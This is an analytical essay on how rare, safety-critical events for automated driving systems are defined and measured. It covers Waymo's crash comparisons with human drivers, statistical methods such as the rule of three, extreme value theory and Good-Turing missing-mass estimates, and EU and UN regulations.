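An event's criticality can be scored by multiplying its frequency by its difficulty, measured as the chance of a crash. A cut-in that happens once per 10,000 miles and causes a crash one time in 1,000 scores 10⁻⁷ per mile. A wrong-way driver who appears once per 10 million miles and causes a crash half the time scores 5 × 10⁻⁸. The cut-in counts as twice as critical, although most people would much rather face it than a wrong-way driver. This score is useful for a tester with a limited budget, but it measures expected crashes per mile rather than how dangerous an event is when it happens.

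The chance of a crash also depends on the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two conditions that lead to harm. A triggering condition, such as glare, exposes a weakness in the system and makes it do something unintended, such as overlooking the car ahead. A safety-critical operational situation, such as driving close behind another car on a highway, makes such an error very likely to cause harm. Harm usually requires both. If the camera misses the car ahead in a single frame, the tracking software will probably correct the error. Even if an error persists, the vehicle has nothing to hit on an empty road.

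Glare may be a triggering condition for a vehicle that relies on cameras but not for one that also has lidar. Differences in reaction time can also make the same scene routine for one system and an emergency for another. In the 20-meter example, an ADS that responds after 0.2 seconds needs to brake at 2.8 m/s², which passengers might barely notice. One that takes 1.5 seconds to recognize the slower car has five meters left and needs to brake at 10 m/s², which may be more than its tires can provide.

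Better driving also changes which events count as critical. If an ADS notices the slower car from 60 meters away, it can match its speed with gentle braking of about 1.7 m/s², and the time to collision never falls below six seconds. A team that selects events by time to collision would not record the event, although the other car was just as slow. A collection of critical events from an older version of the software may therefore contain many that are now routine and lack others that a new fault has made dangerous.

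The mix of crashes also changes as a fleet's software improves. Suppose a fleet has 20 crashes a year and its own vehicles cause 10 of them. If a software update reduces those 10 to one, other people will cause 10 of the remaining 11. The typical crash in the fleet's records would then be something like a human driver rear-ending a robotaxi, even though human drivers had not become any worse.

### Definitions fixed by the outside situation

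Defining the event without reference to the vehicle that meets it avoids this dependence. "A stopped school bus with its lights flashing" is the same situation for every ADS. "A vehicle standing in a driving lane" is too, and an observer can count such vehicles from the roadside. In *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (2025), Zimmer and colleagues counted them with cameras on a German autobahn. Over 128 days, their software identified 831,969 vehicles and detected 3,748 standing in a driving lane, or about one in 222. Some may have been in ordinary traffic jams, so the count measures how often an approaching vehicle might need to stop, not how often anyone was in danger.

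Regulators need definitions like these for tests that apply to every manufacturer. NHTSA is planning such tests for what it calls "behavioral competencies". In *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, Stillman reports that Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, told Bloomberg that a manufacturer should be able to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements. A manufacturer couldn't know that if the definition of a dangerous situation changed with each software release.

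An outside definition covers only the situations somebody has already thought of. Few people would have listed "pedestrian in a yellow raincoat" as a hazard before Koopman's team came across the problem. Engineers looking for their own system's faults therefore need a definition that depends on the system, even though they can't use the resulting counts to compare their system with a competitor's.

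Outside definitions also make progress easier to track. A stopped school bus is counted however well the vehicle handles it, so a company can measure improvement as a fall in the share of encounters that go wrong. If the company counts only near misses, a drop could mean that the software improved, that the roads were less busy, or that the vehicle had stopped detecting what it nearly hit.

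## Can the risk from rare events be measured?

The four main ways to estimate the risk from rare driving events are to count crashes, extrapolate from near misses, simulate dangerous situations, and estimate how often a fleet will encounter a kind of situation that is new to it. Crash counts already show that Waymo's vehicles have far fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers do. The count of deaths is still too small for such a comparison. The other three methods can estimate risks that counting can't yet, but only by making stronger assumptions.

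### Counting crashes

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, and the chance of one is *p* in every mile. The probability of such a clean record is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ exp(−*pn*),

which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. A fleet with a rate above 3/*n* would therefore have had less than a one-in-20 chance of driving that far without a death. Statisticians call this the rule of three: no events in *n* miles puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 3/*n*.

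*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, used the exact version of this calculation. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 vehicles driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and it would have to do so without a single death. By the same reasoning, a fleet with one death would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and a fleet with two would need about 578 million.

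Estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% takes far more driving. It requires observing (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If a fleet's death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, it must drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer.

The 275 million miles now look achievable. Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, and reported a total of 271.3 million through the end of June. At that pace, about 51 million miles a quarter, a fleet would cover 275 million miles in 16 months but would need more than 50 years to cover 11 billion.

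A fleet that is much safer than human drivers would need far fewer than 11 billion miles to show that it is safer. If it had 80% fewer deaths, it would have about a three-in-four chance of demonstrating an improvement within 435 million miles, because it would probably have no more than one death by then. Kalra and Paddock are right that a safer vehicle's exact rate is harder to measure, since there are fewer events to count, but showing that the rate is below the human one is easier than measuring it exactly.

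### What Waymo's record settles

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table covers the 271.3 million miles to June 2026. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. Each interval gives the reductions compatible with that count, assuming the human rate is exactly right. Waymo argues that nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from its own small number of crashes, because the human sample is so large.

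| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Chance alone can't explain differences this large. The third row is based on only three crashes, and Waymo leaves a crash out of that category if it can't obtain the police report in time. But even if three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be about 90%.

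The results for single cities are less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none there. In Los Angeles, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/67.1, or 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, with only 8.6 million miles, the bound is 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22, so a fleet no safer than human drivers could plausibly have had no serious crashes either. In Austin, the bound of 0.14 is just below the human rate of 0.17, but the upper end of a two-sided interval, as used in the table above, would be slightly above it.

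Waymo says it has driven too few miles to detect a significant difference between its cars and human drivers in fatal crashes, which it doesn't report separately from serious-injury crashes. At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles required.

It is also unclear whether Waymo does better than human drivers in some familiar types of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with an expected 13, but this difference is not statistically significant. The same amount of driving is therefore too little to settle the question for rarer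 crashes, such as those involving mattresses.

Counting crashes has the great advantage of requiring no list of kinds of situation, but it does require a definition of severity and a crash rate that stays the same while the miles accumulate. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases and defends this as common practice in safety research. Pooling works for measuring how safe the service has been, but it gives weaker evidence about the newest release, which might have covered only 34 million miles in two months. If there were no deaths in that distance, the rule of three would put the upper bound at about nine deaths per 100 million miles, eight times the human rate.

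### How sound is the human benchmark?

San Francisco strongly affects the result. It accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, because Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. The benchmark is weighted toward the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and dense areas generally have more crashes. If the San Francisco benchmark were twice the true rate, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 76% instead of 82%.

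Waymo also adjusts for injury crashes that people never report to the police, which it puts at 32% of the total. Without the adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Some adjustment is clearly right, but the 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. It makes no correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments. Human drivers probably report a smaller share of those crashes than Waymo does, so leaving them unadjusted probably understates Waymo's advantage.

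Confusing crashes with crashed vehicles can make a robotaxi fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is. In 2022, the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Each crash in a robotaxi fleet's record usually involves one of its own vehicles, so the fleet's rate is comparable to the 3.3. If it were compared with the 1.9, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would appear to crash 1.8 times as often. In the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues describe Waymo's approach to such comparisons, but they were assessing their own company's service.

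The best independent check comes from IIHS, whose researchers decided for themselves which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless vehicles had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Smart Cities Dive reports rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. A count of 64 is compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 60% to 76%. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

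That interval does not include the uncertainty in the researchers' judgment of which crashes were serious enough to report. They put only 22% of 736 crashes, from all companies, in that category. If they had counted 50% more Waymo crashes, the reduction would have been 53%. But around half of crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police, so the human rate of 4.06 is probably too low.

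Quartz (2026) reports another objection from analysts, that the vehicles travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. This is a reason not to extend the result to rural highways, but it doesn't undermine the comparison itself, which uses human crashes from the same counties and excludes freeways. Because it excludes freeways, the comparison has no bearing on the closed-lane incidents. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

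Another possible objection is that Waymo's cars are newer than most. Waymo's study with the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims from 25 million miles of Waymo driving with claims for recent human-driven models. Waymo describes the study as still under peer review. Its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers of the newer cars and 92% fewer than drivers in general, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

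The human rate also changes. Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. To find the fewest miles that could be enough, they treated this rate as known, and they say that allowing for its uncertainty would raise the total. These criticisms make it uncertain whether the reduction in injury crashes is closer to 70% or 85%, but none of them would change the reduction to an increase.

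### Extrapolating from near misses

A tester who can't wait for enough crashes can measure how close the near misses came and extrapolate to contact. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with such extrapolation. In its most common form, peaks over a threshold, an analyst picks a high threshold *u* and studies only the values beyond it. For most ordinary distributions, if *u* is high enough,

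P(*X* > *u* + *y* | *X* > *u*) ≈ (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ).

This is the generalized Pareto distribution. The scale σ describes how far values typically go beyond the threshold, and the shape ξ determines how the tail falls off. A positive ξ gives a power law, zero gives an exponential, and a negative ξ gives a tail that stops at a maximum. The shifted power law that Chen and colleagues fitted to vehicle accelerations is the same formula with a positive ξ, but they fitted it to all the forecast errors, not only the largest.

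To apply the formula to crashes, the analyst needs a measure in which larger means worse and contact has a known value. Post-encroachment time with a minus sign in front of it works, because it rises as the gap shrinks and reaches zero at a collision. Suppose a fleet crosses paths with pedestrians 100,000 times, and the post-encroachment time is under 1.5 seconds in 400 of those passes. The analyst fits the formula to those 400, finds σ = 0.3 seconds, and uses the fit to estimate how often the post-encroachment time would fall from 1.5 seconds to zero.

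| Shape ξ | Chance that a close pass is a collision | Predicted collisions per 100,000 crossings |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | None | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 in 148 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 58 | 6.9 |

With 400 close passes, the estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 0.05. If the best estimate is −0.1, the data are compatible with values from about −0.2 to 0, and the predicted number of collisions could be anywhere from zero to nearly three. A lower threshold would bring in more data, but the formula might not hold there.

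Songchitruksa and Tarko tested this type of extrapolation on human drivers in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (2006). They measured post-encroachment times at twelve signalized intersections and predicted right-angle collisions with a related method that fits only the closest encounter in each block of time. At seven of the intersections, the prediction fell within the range supported by the intersection's crash history. This result is encouraging for a method that used no crash data, but five misses out of twelve are too many for certifying a vehicle. The short observation periods also made the predictions very uncertain.

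Estimating crash risk from near misses assumes that a crash is a near miss that went slightly further. That may be false for an automated driving system (ADS). Suppose a vehicle leaves at least two seconds between itself and every pedestrian it detects, but fails to detect one in 100,000. An analyst who extrapolated from its encounters with detected pedestrians would predict no collisions, but all its collisions would involve pedestrians it did not detect.

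### Simulating the rare events

Simulated traffic can be as dangerous as the tester likes. O’Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), define the risk as

*p* = P₀(*f*(*X*) ≤ γ).

Here *X* is one simulated drive, P₀ is the distribution of ordinary traffic, and *f* measures safety, for instance by the shortest time to collision during the drive. The tester chooses the threshold γ. Danger is therefore defined by a surrogate measure and a cutoff, and the definition has the weaknesses of both.

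Plain sampling, in which the simulator draws drives from ordinary traffic, is slow. Estimating *p*, the probability that a drive is dangerous, to within a fraction ε requires about 1/(*p*ε²) drives. If one drive in a million is dangerous, an estimate to within 10% requires about 100 million drives.

Importance sampling makes dangerous drives more common and then corrects for having done so. If a drive *x* has probability p₀(*x*) in ordinary traffic and q(*x*) in the altered traffic, each dangerous drive counts as p₀(*x*)/q(*x*) instead of 1. Suppose another car cuts in very closely in one of 10,000 ordinary drives, and the tester raises this to one in ten. In 1,000 simulated drives there are about 100 such cut-ins. If 20 of them end in a crash, each crash counts as 1/1,000, and the estimate is

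20 × (1/1,000) / 1,000 = 2 in 100,000 drives.

Plain sampling would need about a million drives to see the same 20 crashes.

In practice, testers don't know beforehand which traffic to make more common. O'Kelly and colleagues used a method that runs a batch of simulated drives, selects the most dangerous (typically the worst 1% to 20%), makes drives like those more likely in the next batch, and repeats. They tested two driving programs on a simulated two-kilometer stretch of Interstate 80 in California, among five other cars controlled by a neural network trained on recordings of real traffic. The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous drives as plain sampling. If a twentyfold gain carried over to the one-in-a-million case, the tester would still need about five million drives.

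*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), by Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues, reports a much larger gain, estimating that its method speeds up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. The method trains the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous maneuvers at the moments when these matter most. The training applies the idea behind Liu and Feng's theorem by cutting the uneventful moments out of each recorded drive and joining up the critical ones. The same kind of correction keeps the risk estimate right on average. The team also ran the method on test tracks, where a real car responded to simulated traffic.

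The estimate is right on average only for the simulated world. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the probability is meaningful only if the distribution of ordinary traffic can be estimated. If the model makes drivers run red lights ten times too rarely, the estimated risk from red-light running will be about ten times too low, however many drives the tester simulates. An event to which the model gives zero probability, such as the woman chasing a duck, adds nothing to the estimate under any sampling method, because its weight in the correction is also zero.

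In simulations by Chen and colleagues, drivers crashed regularly under one assumed distribution of accelerations and never under the other. A tester could have measured either rate precisely, even if the assumed distribution was wrong. The recordings used to build such models contain few examples of the rare behavior that matters here.

Testers can get around this problem by starting from real crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The dangerous behavior in these tests is real, so the tester doesn't have to model how often people drive that way. But because the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had, it can't reveal situations that people handle easily and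 software doesn't, such as a stopped school bus.

### How much is still unseen?

Developers also need to know how much of the risk comes from kinds of situation that nobody has recorded yet. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) reports that ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, requires developers to evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly and to prove through statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough.

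A rule that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing, estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next event will be of a kind not yet observed:

missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of events seen.

To see why this works, suppose an engineer removes one surprise at random from a list of 1,000. It is new compared with the other 999 only if its kind appears once in the full list. The share of such surprises therefore estimates how often the next one will be new. If kind *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the expected missing mass after *n* events is the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*. The expected value of the estimate is the same sum with *n* − 1 in place of *n*, so the two are almost equal. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives the formal definitions and shows that the missing mass is rarely far from its expected value.

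Koopman's two fleets each meet about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, so the total count can't distinguish them. The Good-Turing rule distinguishes them by estimating the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of surprises. In the fleet with 100 kinds, each kind turns up about ten times and almost certainly none turns up exactly once, so the estimate is close to zero. In the fleet with 100,000 kinds, about 990 kinds turn up exactly once, so the estimate is 990/1,000, or 99%. The second fleet's engineers would know that nearly every future surprise will be new to them, without knowing how many kinds there are.

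The rule would also have given a warning to the engineers of the mixed fleet, in which half the surprises come from 100 kinds and half from 100,000. After a billion miles, about 500 of the fleet's 1,000 surprises would be the only ones of their kind, so the estimate would be about 50%. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) says that if triggering events have a heavy tail, it may be too expensive to find enough of the unknown hazards before deployment. If a company's Good-Turing estimate is high and hardly falls as the miles add up, that would be a sign that the company is in this position.

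A thousand events are enough for a useful estimate of the missing mass. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the rule's expected squared error is at most about 0.62/*n* for any distribution. With 1,000 events, the typical error is therefore no more than 2.5 percentage points, and the paper shows that no method can guarantee one below about 1.6 points. The estimate can distinguish 0% from 99%, but it can't show that the missing mass is below one in a million. The missing mass also doesn't measure harm, so an unseen 1% of events could include the worst crashes.

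One example of a kind of surprise may not be enough to train on. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends missing mass to the total probability of everything with fewer than some minimum number of examples. For the fleet with 100 kinds, the missing mass is close to zero, but if a network needed ten examples of each kind, about 46% of surprises would still be of kinds with too few examples. A figure like this would quantify "under-represented in the training data", the phrase in Koopman's definition of an edge case.

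*Blind-Spot Mass*, which studies small sensing devices rather than cars, reports that few people have connected estimates of unseen events to the risk of deploying machine-learning systems. Some driving researchers measure how complete a dataset is by estimating how the details of each recorded activity are distributed. This can reveal gaps in the data on lane changes, for example, but it doesn't measure the chance of encountering an activity that is missing from the dataset.

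One likely obstacle is that the rule needs an agreed way of grouping events. Two engineers can group the same 1,000 encounters with objects in the lane differently and get different estimates, each correct for its grouping. If one engineer counts all the encounters as one kind, no kind appears exactly once, and the estimated missing mass is zero. The other might use 1,000 equally likely kinds, of which about 368 would appear exactly once, giving an estimate of 37%.

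The rule also assumes that events are independent, but a fleet's failures often are not, as when seven Waymo vehicles entered freeway construction zones on the same day. If every new kind of failure appeared in a cluster like that, no kind would ever appear exactly once, and the estimate would be zero even though new kinds kept appearing. Counting each cluster as one event avoids this error, but someone must decide which incidents belong to the same cluster.

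### One program in thousands of cars

Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, while the vehicles in a fleet run largely the same software and may rely on the same remote staff. A situation that causes one vehicle to make an error may therefore cause hundreds to make it at once.

This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut off power to about 130,000 customers and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo vehicles stopped at intersections and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later said that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant. The vehicles had passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed.

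Tests of single cars could easily miss this. Suppose the assistants can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive two. Every car gets help within seconds, and a tester who sent one car to a dark signal a thousand times would find no problem. If an outage raises requests to 20 a minute, 300 cars are waiting after half an hour. The queue forms because the requests arrive closer together, even though the software and the intersections are the same as before.

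The 7,000 dark signals are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they all came from one outage. A company that wants to know how its service copes with outages has a sample of one. The rule of three likewise requires independent tests. If a fleet passes 7,000 closed lanes without entering any, and each pass is an independent test, the upper bound on its failure rate is about one in 2,300. But if the 7,000 passes were at 1,000 closures, and all the cars at any one closure would have done the same thing, there were only 1,000 independent tests, and the upper bound is about one in 333.

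Dependence also matters within a single drive. As *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* explains, the conditions that expose a system's weaknesses are generally not independent of the scenario. Suppose a car spends 1% of its time near children crossing the road and 1% of its time facing a low sun. If the two were independent, we could multiply the rates and find that they coincide in 0.01% of its driving. But children walk to school in the morning, when the winter sun is low, so the real figure could be several times higher, and multiplying the rates would underestimate the risk.

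Average rates also hide clusters. A fleet whose cars block 52 streets in one evening has the same annual total as a fleet whose cars block one street a week, but it is much worse for an ambulance.

A shared program can also spread a fault through a whole fleet with one update, as Waymo's school-bus release did in 2025. Crash counts would be slow to reveal a serious fault. A fleet driving 3.9 million miles a week, about Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026, would go nearly 12 weeks on average before the first death, even if an update had doubled its death rate from the human level. But an effective repair can reach every car just as quickly as a fault, while there is no way to correct all human drivers at once.

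## What would a complete definition have to state, and why is there none?

A definition that two teams could apply to the same recordings and get the same answer would have to state eight things. None of them is hard to write down, as this invented example shows:

- the system and its ODD: release 12 of one company's ADS, on surface streets in Phoenix, at any hour;
- the exposure: 100 million driverless miles, starting on 1 January;
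- the event rule: any contact that causes an injury or at least $1,000 of damage;
- the grouping into kinds: two events are of the same kind if the vehicle should have responded in the same way;
- the severity scale: 1 point for damage or a minor injury, 100 for a serious injury, 1,000 for a death;
- the tail quantity: the number of events per 100 million miles that score 100 points or more;
- dependent events: failures by several vehicles at the same place on the same day count as one;
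- updating: the count restarts with every release that changes how the vehicle plans its movements.

People could object to every line, but they would at least know what they were objecting to. The event rule leaves out all of Waymo's entries into closed lanes in autumn 2026, since no vehicle hit anything. And because the count restarts with each release, few releases would ever reach 100 million miles.

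The sixth item, the tail quantity, needs the most explanation because there are several reasonable choices for it, and which of two systems counts as safer can depend on the choice.

### Two invented systems, five tail quantities

Suppose systems A and B each drive 100 million miles on the same roads, and each fails 500 times on average. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Kind of situation | Encounters | Points lost per failure | Failures by A | Failures by B |
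|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking in a tight space | 100,000 | 1 | 490 | 495 |
| Car stalled just past a bend | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 1,000 odd situations | 0.1 each, 100 in all | 1,000 | 0 | 0.005 each, 5 in all |

A hits every stalled car it meets. B handles stalled cars but fails in one of 20 encounters with each odd situation. Counting a failure as severe if it costs 100 points or more, the five candidates come out like this:

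| Tail quantity | A | B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe failures per 100 million miles | 10 | 5 | B |
| Kinds of failure that occur less than once per 100 million miles | 0 | 1,000 | A |
| Missing mass: chance that the next severe failure is of a new kind | 0.005% | 99.5% | A |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of failures | 100 | 1,000 | A |
| Worst scenario: highest average loss per encounter in any one kind | 100 | 50 | B |

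The missing mass is tiny for A because A hits ten stalled cars on average in 100 million miles, so the chance that it hits none over that distance is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. B's severe failures are spread across so many kinds that nearly every one is of a kind not seen before.

An engineer would probably prefer A, since a single repair would remove all its severe failures. A passenger might care more about total harm, which is 1,490 points for A and 5,495 for B. But B would have the lower total if the severity scale counted a death as less than about two serious injuries, instead of ten.

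Some of these quantities are also easy to distort. If the missing mass covered all failures and not only severe ones, B's figure would drop from 99.5% to about 1%, because most of its failures are parking bumps. If B had ten times as many parking bumps and were otherwise unchanged, the worst 1% of its failures would include dozens of them. The average loss in that 1% would then fall from 1,000 points to about 102, even though B had become worse at parking.

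### Mobileye's worst-scenario criterion

The last row of the table follows Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's "scenario boosting" criterion. They propose it because ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all driving. Suppose a vehicle always fails when a motorcycle rider is lying in the road, which happens with a very small probability *p*. The failure adds only about *p* to the average loss, so training hardly corrects it, and the mean time between failures may look acceptable. They consider a long time between failures necessary for safety but not sufficient.

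Their alternative is to make this quantity as small as possible:

max over *s* in *S* of E[ℓ(*f*_θ(*x*), *y*)], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *G*(*s*).

Here *s* is a scenario, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", and *S* is the set of all scenarios under consideration. *G*(*s*) generates variations of the scenario, each with an input *x* and a correct answer *y*. The loss ℓ measures how far the network's output *f*_θ(*x*) is from *y*. One averages the loss within each scenario, then takes the scenario with the highest average. Averaging protects against bad data, because one mislabeled image could determine a maximum taken over single examples.

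The formula gives a criterion for the long tail that does not include frequency, so a scenario that occurs once in a trillion miles counts as much as one that occurs daily. This suits a developer who wants no systematic failures anywhere, but it is less useful for estimating how many people a fleet will injure.

The result also depends on how *S* divides up driving. If *S* held a single scenario that covered all driving in its usual proportions, the formula would reduce to the ordinary average. If every example were its own scenario, it would give the maximum over examples, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua reject. Suppose B failed every time in 50 of the odd situations and never in the other 950. It would still have five severe failures, but its worst-scenario score would rise from 50 to 1,000, and A would now be the better system. If all 1,000 situations were grouped into one scenario, B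 would score 50 either way.

In practice, Mobileye's tool Meteor supplies the scenarios, and a reproducible error is "simply a scenario the VLRM agent can name", where the agent is the vision-language model inside Meteor. A failure that recurs but has no obvious description in words would not meet this criterion. Meteor may also miss the true worst scenario, in which case the score is too low.

### What do the rules already fix?

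*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has the most detailed rules. It governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU for set areas, set routes and automated parking. For some ordinary dangers, it specifies the event and the required response in numbers. If an automated vehicle with belted passengers is closing at 60 km/h on a vehicle that cuts in, it must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is above 1.64 seconds. This rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the automated vehicle must also avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at 5 km/h or less.

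These are familiar kinds of situation. For the rest, the manufacturer must generate its own scenarios to cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations" and document how it did so. The regulation defines critical scenarios partly through edge cases, such as "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence", but doesn't specify a probability. Its other examples include heavy rain, which is not rare in much of Europe. A critical scenario must also lead to emergency operation of the ADS, so a situation could stop being critical once the software can handle it without emergency operation.

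The regulation requires the vehicle to cope with all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios in its ODD, so the scope of the requirement depends largely on what "reasonably foreseeable" means. None of the regulation's 35 definitions covers the phrase. A mattress on a motorway is certainly foreseeable, but a company and a victim's lawyer might well disagree about a woman in a wheelchair chasing a duck.

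The manufacturer also sets the ODD and the acceptance criteria. A footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as a possible criterion. For a vehicle that averages 30 miles per hour, this is one death per 300 million miles, about a third of the American human rate. For a shuttle that averages 10 miles per hour, it is one per 100 million miles, so a limit per hour allows slower vehicles more deaths per mile. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate this rate directly. When the regulation took effect, at most 1,500 vehicles of one type could be registered a year, and 1,500 vehicles driving around the clock would need more than two years to accumulate those hours.

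Under the regulation, a risk is unreasonable if the "overall level of risk" is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. Because this standard measures total risk, a fleet could meet it even if it hit every fallen motorcyclist it encountered. The separate duty to handle foreseeable critical scenarios should prevent that.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the limit of 1,500 for automated valet parking and added tests for it. The approval authority now sets the pass and fail criteria for those tests, but the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object" that testers place in the vehicle's way. This object is defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to. If that definition is read literally, a system that can't detect a toddler would be tested with something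 larger. However, the amendment also requires the system to avoid all collisions with road users in its path, so a manufacturer could not excuse hitting a toddler on the ground that the system can't detect one.

### Standards and the new global rules

Under ISO 21448, as Koopman and Widen describe it, developers shrink the group of "unknown hazardous" scenarios until no unreasonable risk remains. The standard takes its definition of unreasonable risk from ISO 26262, which refers to what is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". A manufacturer can't determine from that wording how small the unknown group has to be.

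UL 4600 gives the manufacturer even more freedom, because whoever writes the safety case (the argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) also defines "safe". But it strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require this, and that carmakers usually judge hazards one by one. Judged that way, each of the 100,000 kinds of surprise in Koopman's second fleet would look negligible, however large their combined risk.

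In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for automated driving, UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The first of the two texts is a global technical regulation. Countries then either work it into their own law or explain why they can't, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The second text, on vehicle approval, is still pending. A 30 July notice from the United Nations (2026) gives the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object, and more than a fifth of them would have to object to block the text.

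GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a collection of session reports, records the drafting group's co-chair telling the forum in March that the texts rely more on companies' safety management, safety cases and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft, likewise found no objective and quantitative performance requirements in the global technical regulation. Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by a company that sells vehicle security software, says an ADS must be at least as safe as a competent human driver and must prevent the same "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" deaths and injuries, again within its ODD.

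Two of the eight parts are still under discussion there. Draft guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs sets thresholds for the "critical occurrences" that companies must report, which would amount to an event rule. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed objective, measurable criteria for the classes of occurrence in October 2026, along with an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. The recovery plan concerns dependent events, but a plan for restarting vehicles doesn't settle whether 300 stranded vehicles count as one failure or 300.

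These rules let companies adapt their evidence to very different vehicles, which is reasonable when the technology changes every few months. But two approved vehicles may have met different criteria, so approval alone doesn't show which one handles rare situations better.

### Why has nobody agreed on a definition?

There are at least four plausible reasons why no complete definition exists. The facts behind the first three are well documented, but it is an inference that any of them prevented agreement.

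People need different quantities for different jobs. Koopman and Widen report that NHTSA treats a safety defect as a specific behavior or other problem that it can link to a pattern of losses, and has not historically asked whether a vehicle is safer overall. Waymo and Cruise have mainly promoted comparisons of overall safety with human drivers. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same fleet. Mobileye needs a quantity it can train a network on.

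Kinds of situation also have no natural boundaries, and Zhang and colleagues call the number of possible scenarios "virtually infinite". This makes agreement harder but not impossible, because a committee can choose where to set the boundaries. The EU regulation measures the time to collision in a cut-in from the moment the other vehicle is more than 30 centimeters into the lane. The choice of 30 centimeters rather than 25 is arbitrary, but it lets everyone use the same number.

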